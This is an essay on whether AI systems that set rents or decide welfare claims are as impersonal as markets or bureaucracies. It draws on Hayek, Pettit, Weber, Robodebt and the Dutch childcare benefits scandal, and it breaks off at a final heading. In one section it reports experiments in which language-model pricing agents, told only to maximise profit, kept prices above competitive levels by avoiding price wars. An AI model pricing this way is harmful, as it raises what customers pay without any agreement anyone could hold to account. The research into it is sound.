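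A social media feed is a company's ranking of posts, based on weights such as how much a comment counts compared with a like. The company's owner can quickly raise the weight of his own posts without telling anyone. Farrell and Shalizi point out that companies can change the models behind feeds much more quickly than large language models, which are very expensive to train. The feed may still seem as impersonal as a market price to a user, because usually no employee decides which posts she sees.

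That expense offers little protection with a language-model agent, which is a language model with tools and a goal that acts in steps and adjusts to the results. Its operator can rewrite the hidden instructions it receives before each task without changing the model. Farrell and Shalizi note that such instructions can also change quickly. An agent that sets rents could receive a new instruction about one neighborhood in the morning and apply it by noon.

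Giving reasons is the one respect in which an AI agent is less like a market than a human official is. Asked why it refused a claim, an agent will answer immediately and at length, but it is hard to know whether that answer describes what produced the refusal. Farrell observed that one can in principle follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision, whereas tracing a language model's output back through its training is extremely hard. The agent's answer may also change with the wording of the question. A claimant therefore gets an explanation that a market could never give her, but she may be unable to rely on it in an appeal.

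### Values, owners and shared mistakes

Developers try to choose how their models behave, with some success. They pay people to rate a model's answers, then train it toward the answers that score well. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which trained its models to avoid direct answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, though they describe this training as spotty. Danzig would reply that markets and bureaucracies also contain hidden values, which people usually discover when something goes wrong. That is true of the Chicago grain grades. But no one could have changed the values of the whole grain trade by rewriting a page of instructions, as a developer can try to do with a model.

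People disagree about how much control developers have. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicted in 2025 that when executives said "jump," as many as millions of AI agents would ask "how high?" Farrell and Shalizi think such predictions misunderstand both AI and bureaucracy. They make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than supporters hope and critics fear. Nobody knows exactly how a model compresses its inputs, so its results are hard to tilt precisely.

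This limits anyone who wants to use a model against one particular tenant. It matters less to an owner who wants landlords to earn more. He doesn't need to predict each apartment's rent as long as the average goes up, and a crude instruction may be enough to raise it.

Few companies can give such instructions to the strongest models. The two models that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, belong to Anthropic and OpenAI. If a hundred cities leased their rent-setting models from those two companies, half from each, a change at one company could alter rents in fifty cities. Farrell and Shalizi add that control would spread out if small, cheap models could do much of what large ones do. Many owners can run a small model, and a city that disliked its supplier's changes could switch to another supplier or run its own model.

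Copies of one model also make the same mistakes. Suppose five management companies screen prospective tenants, and each wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If all five use the same model, they all reject the same one in ten. Each company makes as many mistakes as before, so none has a reason to notice. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

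Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that each pair's errors had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data is one likely cause. But the figures exaggerate how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. Three forecasters who gave every event an even chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even with nothing else in common. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. The correlations are therefore a reason to test models for shared errors before relying on several of them, but they don't show that people would do better.

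Shared mistakes make AI less like a market. An applicant rejected by one landlord over an unusual work history may be accepted by the next, but probably not if both use the same software. Shared mistakes do not by themselves make a process less impersonal, since the interest-rate rule also gets every case wrong at once if its formula is bad.

### Models that carry out long tasks

Farrell and colleagues claimed in *Science* in March 2025 that large models are not agents, which was easier to defend then than it is now. That month Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

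In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown from 50 minutes to about six hours in the 20 months between the two reports. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he analyzed METR's data, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. He could not test whether METR had timed more skilled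 people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

To complete a long software task, a system has to try something, see that a test fails, work out why and try something else. It cannot just retrieve a passage someone once wrote. It has to act on a changing environment and revise its approach in response to evidence, two of the abilities that Farrell and colleagues reserve for agents. They accepted that an artificial system might one day have such abilities but thought that existing ones were very far from it. Their description of what models are made from can still be right, since an agent can be trained largely on other people's writing, as a lawyer is.

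Models remain weaker on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. These results somewhat support the view that models are poor at forming worthwhile goals of their own.

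A rent-setting agent does not need goals of its own, because the city supplies them. Suppose the city tells it to keep apartments occupied and landlords solvent. It tries $1,900 for a vacant apartment, finds no tenant, looks at similar buildings and settles on $1,840. Philosophers can disagree about whether it intended that rent as a landlord would, but it did choose the rent for that apartment as a means to an end. If tenants find a loophole in a fixed formula, the loophole stays open until someone amends the formula, whereas an agent may notice it and close it without asking anyone. The agent's adjustments also come from one system pursuing one set of instructions, while similar adjustments in a market come from many people with different aims.

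### Taking control out of anyone's hands

Some forms of AI therefore support step (3) much better than others. A risk score whose factors and threshold are fixed by law has all three marks about as well as the interest-rate rule does. A language model comes close on redirection if the city publishes its instructions, keeps the same version for a set period and lets outsiders confirm that nobody has altered the instructions or the model. The model would still select each rent, but no one could redirect it. An agent that runs on a company's servers under instructions the company can rewrite fails the redirection test, and so does the feed.

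Control could also be spread among many agents. If each landlord and tenant had an agent to bargain over rent, every agent would choose its own offers but nobody would choose the general level of rents, just as in the present market. Jordan has something close to this in mind. It would work only if the agents had different owners and did not all make the same mistakes, and the correlated forecasting errors are a reason to doubt the second condition.

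Fixing a model in place limits oversight. Danzig recommends treating intelligent machines somewhat like junior officials, whose superiors keep reviewing their work and widen or withdraw their authority accordingly. If a city follows this advice, someone must have the power to intervene in its rent-setting system, so the system can't be as impersonal as a lottery. The city could compromise by letting an auditor suspend the system but not edit its prices, and by requiring a public vote before any change to its instructions. A known mistake would then continue to affect tenants until the vote, unless the auditor switched the system off.

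## Markets as the baseline

In the rent example, AI would replace a market. Friedrich Hayek defended leaving prices to markets on two separate grounds, knowledge and freedom. He argued that prices bring together facts that no authority could collect, and that people do better to submit to forces nobody directs than to another person's will. An AI might eventually bring together as many facts as a market does and still leave tenants subject to the will of the AI's owner.

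### Prices and scattered knowledge

Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no single mind knows all of a society's resources and wants. If one did, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. The knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns particular times and places. One person may know of an idle machine, and another of a ship that will otherwise sail half empty. Hayek also gives the example of the real-estate agent, whose knowledge consists almost entirely of temporary opportunities.

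Prices let people respond to events they have never heard of. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes more expensive, so manufacturers use less of it and look for substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, so their users economize. Hardly any of these people know which event caused the change, and Hayek thought it very significant that they don't need to know.

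Hayek doubted that a central board could do as well as a market, because the facts would reach it as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality. Those differences may be crucial to a particular decision, so he wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". A landlord, for example, knows that one of his apartments is above a noisy bar and that the couple looking at it work nights. He can get a rough idea of everything else he needs to know about the city from the going rent.

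Language models weaken the point about statistics. A city could use one to read every lease, repair request and complaint in the tenant's own words and set a separate rent for each apartment. Hayek allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same result as the price system. This gives people who want to revive central planning with AI an argument, since a system with enough computing power and reports might become the mind that Hayek thought would never exist.

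The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* gives a Hayekian reply that no computer could solve the planner's problem, because the necessary information does not exist until people trade. For example, some buyers who at first think a product is overpriced see it selling fast and discover that they would rather pay the price than go without. If a planner had surveyed them a week earlier, they would have honestly given a different answer.

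This reply works well against a planner who abolishes trading, but less well against an AI that experiments. A rent-setter that lowers its price when no tenant appears produces new information much as a landlord does. But if it is the only one setting rents, its results show what tenants will pay rather than leave the city, not whether a rival could have housed them for less. According to the encyclopedia, Soviet planners filled such gaps by checking prices on international markets. A city could similarly check rents in neighboring cities, but this would stop working if those cities bought the same system. AI can probably match the market's use of knowledge, as long as enough people somewhere still make and refuse offers.

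### Submitting to nobody's will

Hayek's other defense of markets does not depend on how much anyone knows. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that a competitive price "is not determined by the conscious will of anybody" (Hayek, 1944). A tenant who cannot afford to live near her job is priced out because other people want the same apartments, not because someone disapproves of her. If one landlord turns her away, she can try another. A monopolist would have her at his mercy, and Hayek thought that an authority running the whole economy would be the most powerful monopolist conceivable. He expected it to help people whose aims it approved of and obstruct the rest, rather than act out of greed, and he noted that it could discriminate between individuals as much as it liked.

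Hayek admitted that prices are often cruelly high, and that people naturally resent forces that upset their plans for reasons they cannot understand. But he thought the only alternative to markets was "an equally uncontrollable and therefore arbitrary power of other men".

Suppose the city's AI sets the same rents the market would have, so a tenant pays $1,840 either way. The AI has matched the market on knowledge. But if the tenant organizes a protest, the mayor can now have her rent raised to $2,300. Even if he never does, she has a new reason to stay on good terms with him. Better predictions would not help her, because the mayor can overrule them.

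Hayek saw only two possibilities, the impersonal discipline of the market and the will of a few individuals. An AI system whose published instructions nobody can quietly change might be a third. Nobody could redirect it at will, but it could be slow to respond if its instructions were wrong, and Hayek thought an economy's main problem was adapting quickly to change. If a flood made a whole district dangerous, landlords and tenants in a market would adjust within days, and nobody would need the power to change every rent in the city. It is hard to design an AI that adapts as quickly without giving someone that power.

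### Whether a market can dominate people

The philosopher Philip Pettit makes the idea of submitting to nobody's will more precise. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are free when nobody dominates them. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not that power is used. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. As Nicholas Vrousalis explains in *The Capitalist Cage* (2020), Pettit counts power as arbitrary when it fails to track the interests of the people subject to it.

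Earlier republicans thought that depending on markets was incompatible with freedom. According to MacGilvray (2022), in *Republican Freedom*, Pettit disagrees because markets do not impose anyone's will and so do not threaten freedom directly. On this view, a high market rent reduces the tenant's options without giving her a master. By the same reasoning, people in a market are no longer free once someone gains power over them, as the only landlord in a remote mining town would. Pettit's view therefore supports comparing a market with an AI that nobody can redirect. It also counts against an AI whose owner can change the rents at will, even if the rents are fair and the owner never interferes.

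MacGilvray rejects the distinction on which this argument depends. He thinks what matters is whether a constraint makes a person less fit to be held responsible for what she does, however the constraint arose. Suppose a tenant spends so much on rent that she can't afford to leave a job where her boss tells her to falsify records. If the rent has left her without a real choice, it doesn't matter whether a market, an official or an AI set it. If MacGilvray is right, proponents of AI authority gain nothing by pointing out that nobody chose the old rents, and have to show that tenants would be better placed under rents set by an AI.

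The political theorist William Clare Roberts argues that markets themselves dominate people. In Polychroniou's *Dismantling Domination*, an interview about Roberts's book on Karl Marx, he says that capitalists, like workers, depend on the market, and that other capitalists will replace them if they do not act as it requires. Everyone's livelihood depends on "the unpredictable and uncontrollable decisions of many others", which Roberts calls impersonal domination. For example, a landlord who would like to charge less may have a mortgage that he can pay only by charging the going rate.

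If Roberts is right, step (4) of the baseline argument is wrong to treat people's tolerance of markets as a sign that they should tolerate AI, because perhaps they should tolerate neither. An AI that set exactly the same rents as the market would reproduce the market's domination too. Roberts's view doesn't support AI planning either, since he says that command economies ended in catastrophe and regrets that socialists came to see control and planning as more important than giving everyone the power to resist. As he reads Marx, workers should elect their managers and debate what to produce. He would presumably ask whether tenants have any say over the system that sets their rents.

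Vrousalis also thinks that capitalism involves domination, but he denies that a structure can dominate anyone. Only people or groups can, though they don't have to plan it. He imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, where a prisoner becomes a guard by squeezing through one of a few loopholes. Each guard enforces discipline out of self-interest. The guards remain about 1% of the population "through nobody's plan or intentional design", but they still have power over the prisoners. Vrousalis thinks capitalists have similar power over workers, and that the state maintains it by enforcing property rights.

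He does not object to prices that only signal scarcity. He compares two bosses who each tell a cook to use mushrooms instead of tomatoes. Bill owns the business, and the cook knows that Bill might fire her if she disobeys. Rosa works in an economy where taxes equalize incomes after production, so the cook learns from her only that tomatoes would waste resources. An AI that told people which neighborhoods were short of apartments would be like Rosa. If the same AI set rents that landlords could enforce by eviction, it would be more like Bill, even if its figures were identical.

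These disagreements affect how much support markets give the baseline argument. On Pettit's view, it matters a great deal that nobody chose the old rents. Vrousalis thinks this is a poor excuse, since nobody chose the proportion of guards either. But his example assumes that the prisoners could feasibly live without a prison, and Roberts concedes that we do not yet know how to replace capitalism with something better. A city council choosing a rent system next year can therefore agree with Vrousalis and Roberts about markets and still have to choose between the market, an AI and some modest reform.

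### What pricing programs do to competition

The discussion so far has assumed that an AI replaces the market. More often, competing sellers each use a pricing program and the market still operates. No one then decides the general level of prices, and customers can still go elsewhere, though whether they find a better price depends on whether the programs compete.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in 2020 with simulated sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the experiment and reuses its market. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. For each firm, let *x* = e^((2 − price)/0.25), which shrinks as the firm's price rises. At the scale Fish and colleagues use, firm 1 sells 100*x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1) units. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. This formula gives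 the following profits.

| Situation | Prices | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm does the best it can, given the other's price | $1.47 each | $22 each |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | $1.92 each | $34 each |
| One firm undercuts the monopoly price | $1.66 and $1.92 | $41 and $20 |

A firm that undercuts gains about $7 for one period. If its rival responds with a price war that returns both firms' prices to $1.47, the firm that undercut loses more than $11 in each period of the war. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, as long as each seller expects the other to retaliate.

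The sellers in the 2020 experiment used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and gradually shifts toward those that have earned the most over time. Nobody told them to cooperate, but they reached prices above the competitive level and held them there by answering price cuts with several periods of low prices. Critics doubted this would happen in real markets, because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

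Language models do not need that training. Fish and colleagues gave each firm an agent based on GPT-4 and tested two versions of the agents' instructions, running 21 sessions of 300 periods with each. Each agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. One version included the point that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The other instead repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and it led to substantially higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's.

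The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of the more than 88,000 sentences the agents wrote, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a war than to starting one. So few mentions are weak evidence, so the researchers went back to early periods of each session, replaced the agent's notes with a warning about price wars and ran the market again. The agents then set substantially higher prices, which shows that such warnings affect prices. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when the researchers used GPT-5.2, and when the two firms used different kinds of pricing agent.

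These agents resemble Vrousalis's guards. Each keeps its price high to benefit its own firm, and customers pay more, though nobody planned the overall result. Under Pettit's test, there would be no master here, because the firms' owners asked only for profit. An impersonal process can thus do much of the harm a monopolist would.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the outcome also depends on how a firm sets up its agent. In their main market the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer, which usually drives prices down. They first paired older learning algorithms, and after ten million periods prices were near the competitive level in 25 of 28 pairings. Language-model agents that saw the raw history of both firms' prices and posted a new price every period kept prices high. Prices fell toward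 the competitive level when both firms' agents instead saw summaries of past results and revised their pricing only every 25 periods, by assigning a probability to each possible price.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that a competition authority cannot judge a pricing agent from its instructions and underlying model alone. In some markets with different kinds of agent, one agent held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed well above cost. A customer who saw this undercutting might reasonably think that competition was working.

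These experiments all compare AI with a theoretical competitive price, which real sellers may not charge either, rather than with the people it would replace. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with strong cognitive skills favored keeping prices high, while less skilled managers undercut their competitors and got into more price wars. If a landlord replaces a skilled manager with an AI, rents may change little, but replacing a less skilled one might raise them, because that manager's mistaken price cuts had been saving tenants money.

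Real prices from before and after adoption make a better test. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German gas stations, including local markets with only two competitors. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins rose after both competitors had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had just been better at judging demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The pattern suggests that margins rose because of how the programs responded to each other. Stations chose whether to adopt, so other differences between them could explain part of the rise. Even so, this study comes closest to the comparison described in step (1), and AI does worse than the arrangement it replaced, at least for drivers.

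This may not apply directly to rents in a large city. *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out that most research on pricing algorithms covers only two sellers, usually with identical programs, and that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. A city may have thousands of landlords, though many of them can use the same software.

### The case against RealPage

The US litigation over RealPage concerned shared software that drew on landlords' confidential data. The Justice Department did not allege that programs had learned by themselves to keep prices high. If its allegations were true, a tenant who rejected one landlord's offer could go to another, but the same program might have recommended that landlord's price too.

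RealPage settled, so no trial has established whether the allegations were true. Landlords in the same North Carolina case have been settling separately. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports one such agreement, by a Dallas property manager. According to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone agreed to pay $7 million in penalties to North Carolina, California and seven other states.

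The settlement in the renters' class action in Tennessee covers people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use RealPage's pricing programs, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. The settling companies denied wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices. The court had not decided who was right, according to the website. A legal expert told Strupp that the court's approval of the settlement was "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

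A ban on using competitors' nonpublic data, like the one RealPage accepted, would not have stopped the agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. The agents saw each other's prices, which sellers often publish, but never each other's sales or profits. If landlords gave their pricing to separate agents that watched public listings, rents might rise without any confidential data or any agreement to prosecute. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warning companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad holds the company responsible for the agent it uses, but a court would still have to decide what the company had done wrong if it had only asked for profit.

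### What an AI would have to preserve

People have reason to accept a market largely because they can leave, sellers compete for them, knowledge comes from many places, and no single party sets the prices. Some ways of using AI keep more of these features than others.

| Arrangement | Can a tenant go elsewhere? | Do sellers compete? | Whose knowledge counts? | Can one will set rents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
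| Many independent landlords | Yes, if she can afford to move | Usually | Landlords' and tenants' | No |
| One program advising many landlords | Yes, but perhaps to a similar rent | Less, if it aligns prices | Landlords', pooled by one company | The company has some influence |
| A separate agent for each landlord | Yes | Perhaps not | Landlords' and tenants', through the agents | Not if the agents have different suppliers |
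| One AI that sets every rent | Only by leaving the city | No | Whatever the AI collects | Yes, unless nobody can redirect it |

The option to leave does little for tenants when landlords don't compete. A tenant who can choose among fifty landlords gains nothing if they all charge the monopoly rent, so a city can't show that competition survives by counting landlords or software suppliers. The city would need to compare rents with costs before and after the pricing agents were introduced. If margins rose, it could change what information the agents receive and how often they set prices, since Bichler and colleagues found that such choices can determine whether prices are high or competitive.

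Exit also depends on someone being free to make an exception. Hayek thought that a person who did badly on an authority's standard test could often still get a start in a competitive society by accepting a financial sacrifice. A tenant with a poor credit record might offer a larger deposit or take a noisy apartment above a bar. If every landlord has to follow the AI's assessment of her, none of them can accept that offer. If the AI only advises landlords, they can still accept it, provided they can depart from the advice without penalty.

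Keeping knowledge dispersed means letting some people set rents without the AI. The rents they negotiate would give the AI new prices to learn from, and tenants' choices would show whether they prefer its terms. Tenants freely choosing the AI over ordinary landlords would be much stronger evidence in its favor than a simulation in which it matched last year's rents.

The absence of a single will is the hardest feature to keep, because cities and landlords buy AI from companies that can change it. Using several suppliers helps if their systems don't all respond to the same conditions alike. Hayek gave similar advice about industries where monopoly was unavoidable. He thought customers were in a stronger position when railways, gas and electricity remained separate monopolies than when one authority coordinated them. He also preferred private monopolies under strict public price control to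 state management, even if the service was worse. A city that insists on letting AI set its rents could follow him by giving different districts to different suppliers and capping what each may charge. Tenants could then change suppliers by moving within the city, though they would have less choice than they had among landlords.

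## Bureaucracy as the baseline

A large welfare agency leaves little to any one employee's judgment. A claimant fills in a form, a caseworker checks it against a manual, and a director who has never seen the file signs the decision letter. If nobody there really decides, an AI that takes over the work replaces a routine rather than a human decider, and step (2) of the baseline argument holds for bureaucracies as well as markets.

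### Offices without a decider

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as government by impersonal rules. Officials work from written files, stay within a defined area of responsibility and treat like cases alike. Weber thought a bureaucracy came closer to perfection the more it kept out love, hatred and anything else that nobody can calculate. He wrote that bureaucracy acts "without regard for persons", a phrase he also called the watchword of the market. A caseworker who refuses a claimant for having too much in savings would refuse anyone else with the same savings. Legislators set the limit years earlier, without this claimant in mind. The rule gives her some protection against a caseworker who dislikes her, much as competition protects Hayek's tenant against a hostile landlord.

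The philosopher Hannah Arendt found the same impersonality alarming. In *On Violence* (1970), she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and argued that it was the most tyrannical form of rule, because its intricate system of offices leaves nobody whom people can hold responsible for what is being done. Arendt grants step (2) but draws the opposite lesson from it. If she is right, an AI that is no worse than a bureaucracy in this respect may still be very bad.

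In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands, which is now its usual name. For example, one official drafts a proposal, another estimates the savings, a lawyer raises a doubt that someone later edits out, and a minister signs a summary. Thompson argued that each official is still personally responsible for what they contributed, unless they have an excuse such as ignorance they could not have avoided. On this view, people who say that nobody decided may only mean that nobody has yet worked out who did what.

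An agency's actual policy can also move away from what the legislature enacted, which is called bureaucratic drift. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analyzed it in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and a sequel two years later. Suppose the strictness of a benefits rule runs from 0 to 100. One chamber of the legislature wants 40, the other wants 60, and they compromise on 50. The agency then applies the rule at 58. The first chamber would like to correct this, but the second will block any correction because it now has almost what it wanted. The agency can settle anywhere between 40 and 60 without being overruled. This loss of legislative control doesn't show that nobody decided the policy, because the head of the agency may have chosen 58 on purpose.

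### Discretion at the counter and in the code

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the main challenge to the view that rules settle cases in a bureaucracy. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have too many cases, too little time and rules too general to settle what to do. They cope by developing routines for whom to believe, which file to open first and when to overlook a missing document. Lipsky argued that these choices together make up the policy the public actually gets. If so, a human does decide many claims, and step (2) is false of them. But Lipsky's officials are often hurried and inconsistent, so his evidence gives little support to the idea of an attentive caseworker.

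*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed officials' discretion in Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. At first computers assisted officials, who filled in screens that limited what they could do. Later the computer handled most cases from start to finish, and few staff dealt with individual cases. Discretion moved to the people who designed the system and turned the statute into code. If a law reduces benefits according to "income", for example, a designer has to decide whether a refunded train fare counts. A designer's mistake harms clients across the whole system, not just those of one caseworker.

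Once an agency automates its decisions, a few people settle every case in advance by writing the rules, and nobody decides cases individually. The baseline therefore depends on how much the agency has already automated. An AI that replaces thirty-year-old code takes no individual decisions away from people, whereas one that replaces caseworkers does.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, replaced caseworkers with code that did simple arithmetic. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* noted that it "was not technically an AI system". The Department of Human Services took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over a period, often the whole year, and compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher than the declared income and the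 person did not explain the difference, the department said they owed it money.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The system averages her $13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $500 each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 (an invented rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. It bills her $2,600 plus a 10% penalty, for a total of $2,860. She owes nothing, because the law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight.

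The department had compared tax records with claimants' declarations for years before this. The overview of the Royal Commission's final report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how the two processes differed.

| | Older process | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a mismatch with tax records | An officer reviewed the file | The claimant had to explain it or owe a debt |
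| Who looked for the facts | The officer, who could require pay details from employers | The claimant |
| Use of averaging | In limited cases, often with the claimant's agreement | Automatic if the claimant supplied nothing better |
| Contact with staff | Normal | As little as possible |
| Scale | About 20,000 files a year | 20,000 letters a week from late 2016 |

In the older process, an officer would have contacted the woman in the example, asked her employer for details if necessary, and found that she had been out of work. Officers would also have reached far fewer people. The government planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. Some real debts would have gone uncollected, though the Royal Commission thought the files officers had already reviewed probably accounted for most of the money overpaid in those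 years.

The department unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government later repaid the money and canceled the debts. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

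### Who noticed, and who decided

Many people noticed the error, some before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began raising the problem with her supervisor in early 2016. The Canberra Times reported that she retired in 2017 after her warnings that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded. Members of an appeals tribunal also set aside debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those claimants' debts and did not appeal, but it kept averaging other claimants' income. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other claimants could not easily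 learn of them.

The scheme ended only after two claimants went to the Federal Court and the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, concluded in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. A minister announced the change that November.

At first Robodebt looked like a case of many hands. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge who approved an earlier settlement called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He said that when choosing between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found that two had engaged in serious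 corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent investigator of complaints against government, in 2017. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four and referred no one for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. The class action came to include a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers, but the case settled before any court tried that claim.

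This supports Thompson more than Arendt. No official looked at most of the individual debts, but identifiable people proposed averaging, kept it out of the cabinet paper and defended it afterward. Establishing this took eight years and a public inquiry with legal powers. In 2018, someone could have defended the system by saying that nobody was deciding, but only because there were too few records to show who was. Step (2) also fails for the process that Robodebt replaced, because a compliance officer used to decide whether each debt existed.

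### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did involve a system that learned. For years, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare allowances as fraudsters. It stopped their allowances and demanded large repayments, which led to debt, divorce and children being taken into care, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The cabinet resigned over this in January 2021.

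Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the Dutch tax authority's risk classification model, which used nationality as one factor in scoring how likely applications were to be inaccurate. The model was self-learning, so it could change how it worked in response to experience without a programmer specifying each change. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the Dutch data protection authority called the processing of second nationalities "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". The tax authority should have deleted those records in 2014 but still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018. It said that its model stopped using them in October 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

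Without the model, officials would have chosen which parents to investigate, and there is little reason to think they would have chosen fairly. WTOP (2022) reported that an internal investigation found tax office staff had instructions to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. The office also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that had no statutory basis and was often wrong, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*.

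The model also did not determine what happened to parents once officials found a fault. Under the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, a parent who could not document a small part of her costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance, so a missing receipt for €200 could leave her owing €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Replacing the model with a careful human would have changed which parents faced the rule, but the rule would still have ruined people.

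As in Australia, the warnings came early. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose clients had lost their allowances, pursued the authority for years. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax office, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, and the National Ombudsman criticized its treatment of more than 200 families. Journalists and two members of parliament then kept attention on the case. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the government had acted illegally and that politicians and the press had contributed to hype, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

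The compensation scheme went wrong in the other direction. The government expected several thousand victims and compensated 44,000 people. Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, which at €30,000 or more each would come to at least €600 million. NL Times reported that the junior ministers in charge had blocked the use of records showing that many parents did receive warning letters. NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials would not admit the mistake because they feared being accused of treating people unfairly again. The finance ministry replied that it could not tell how many payments were mistaken without reassessing every file. People made these decisions with good intentions and ample public attention, and may still have got almost half of them wrong.

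### Testing a risk model against caseworkers

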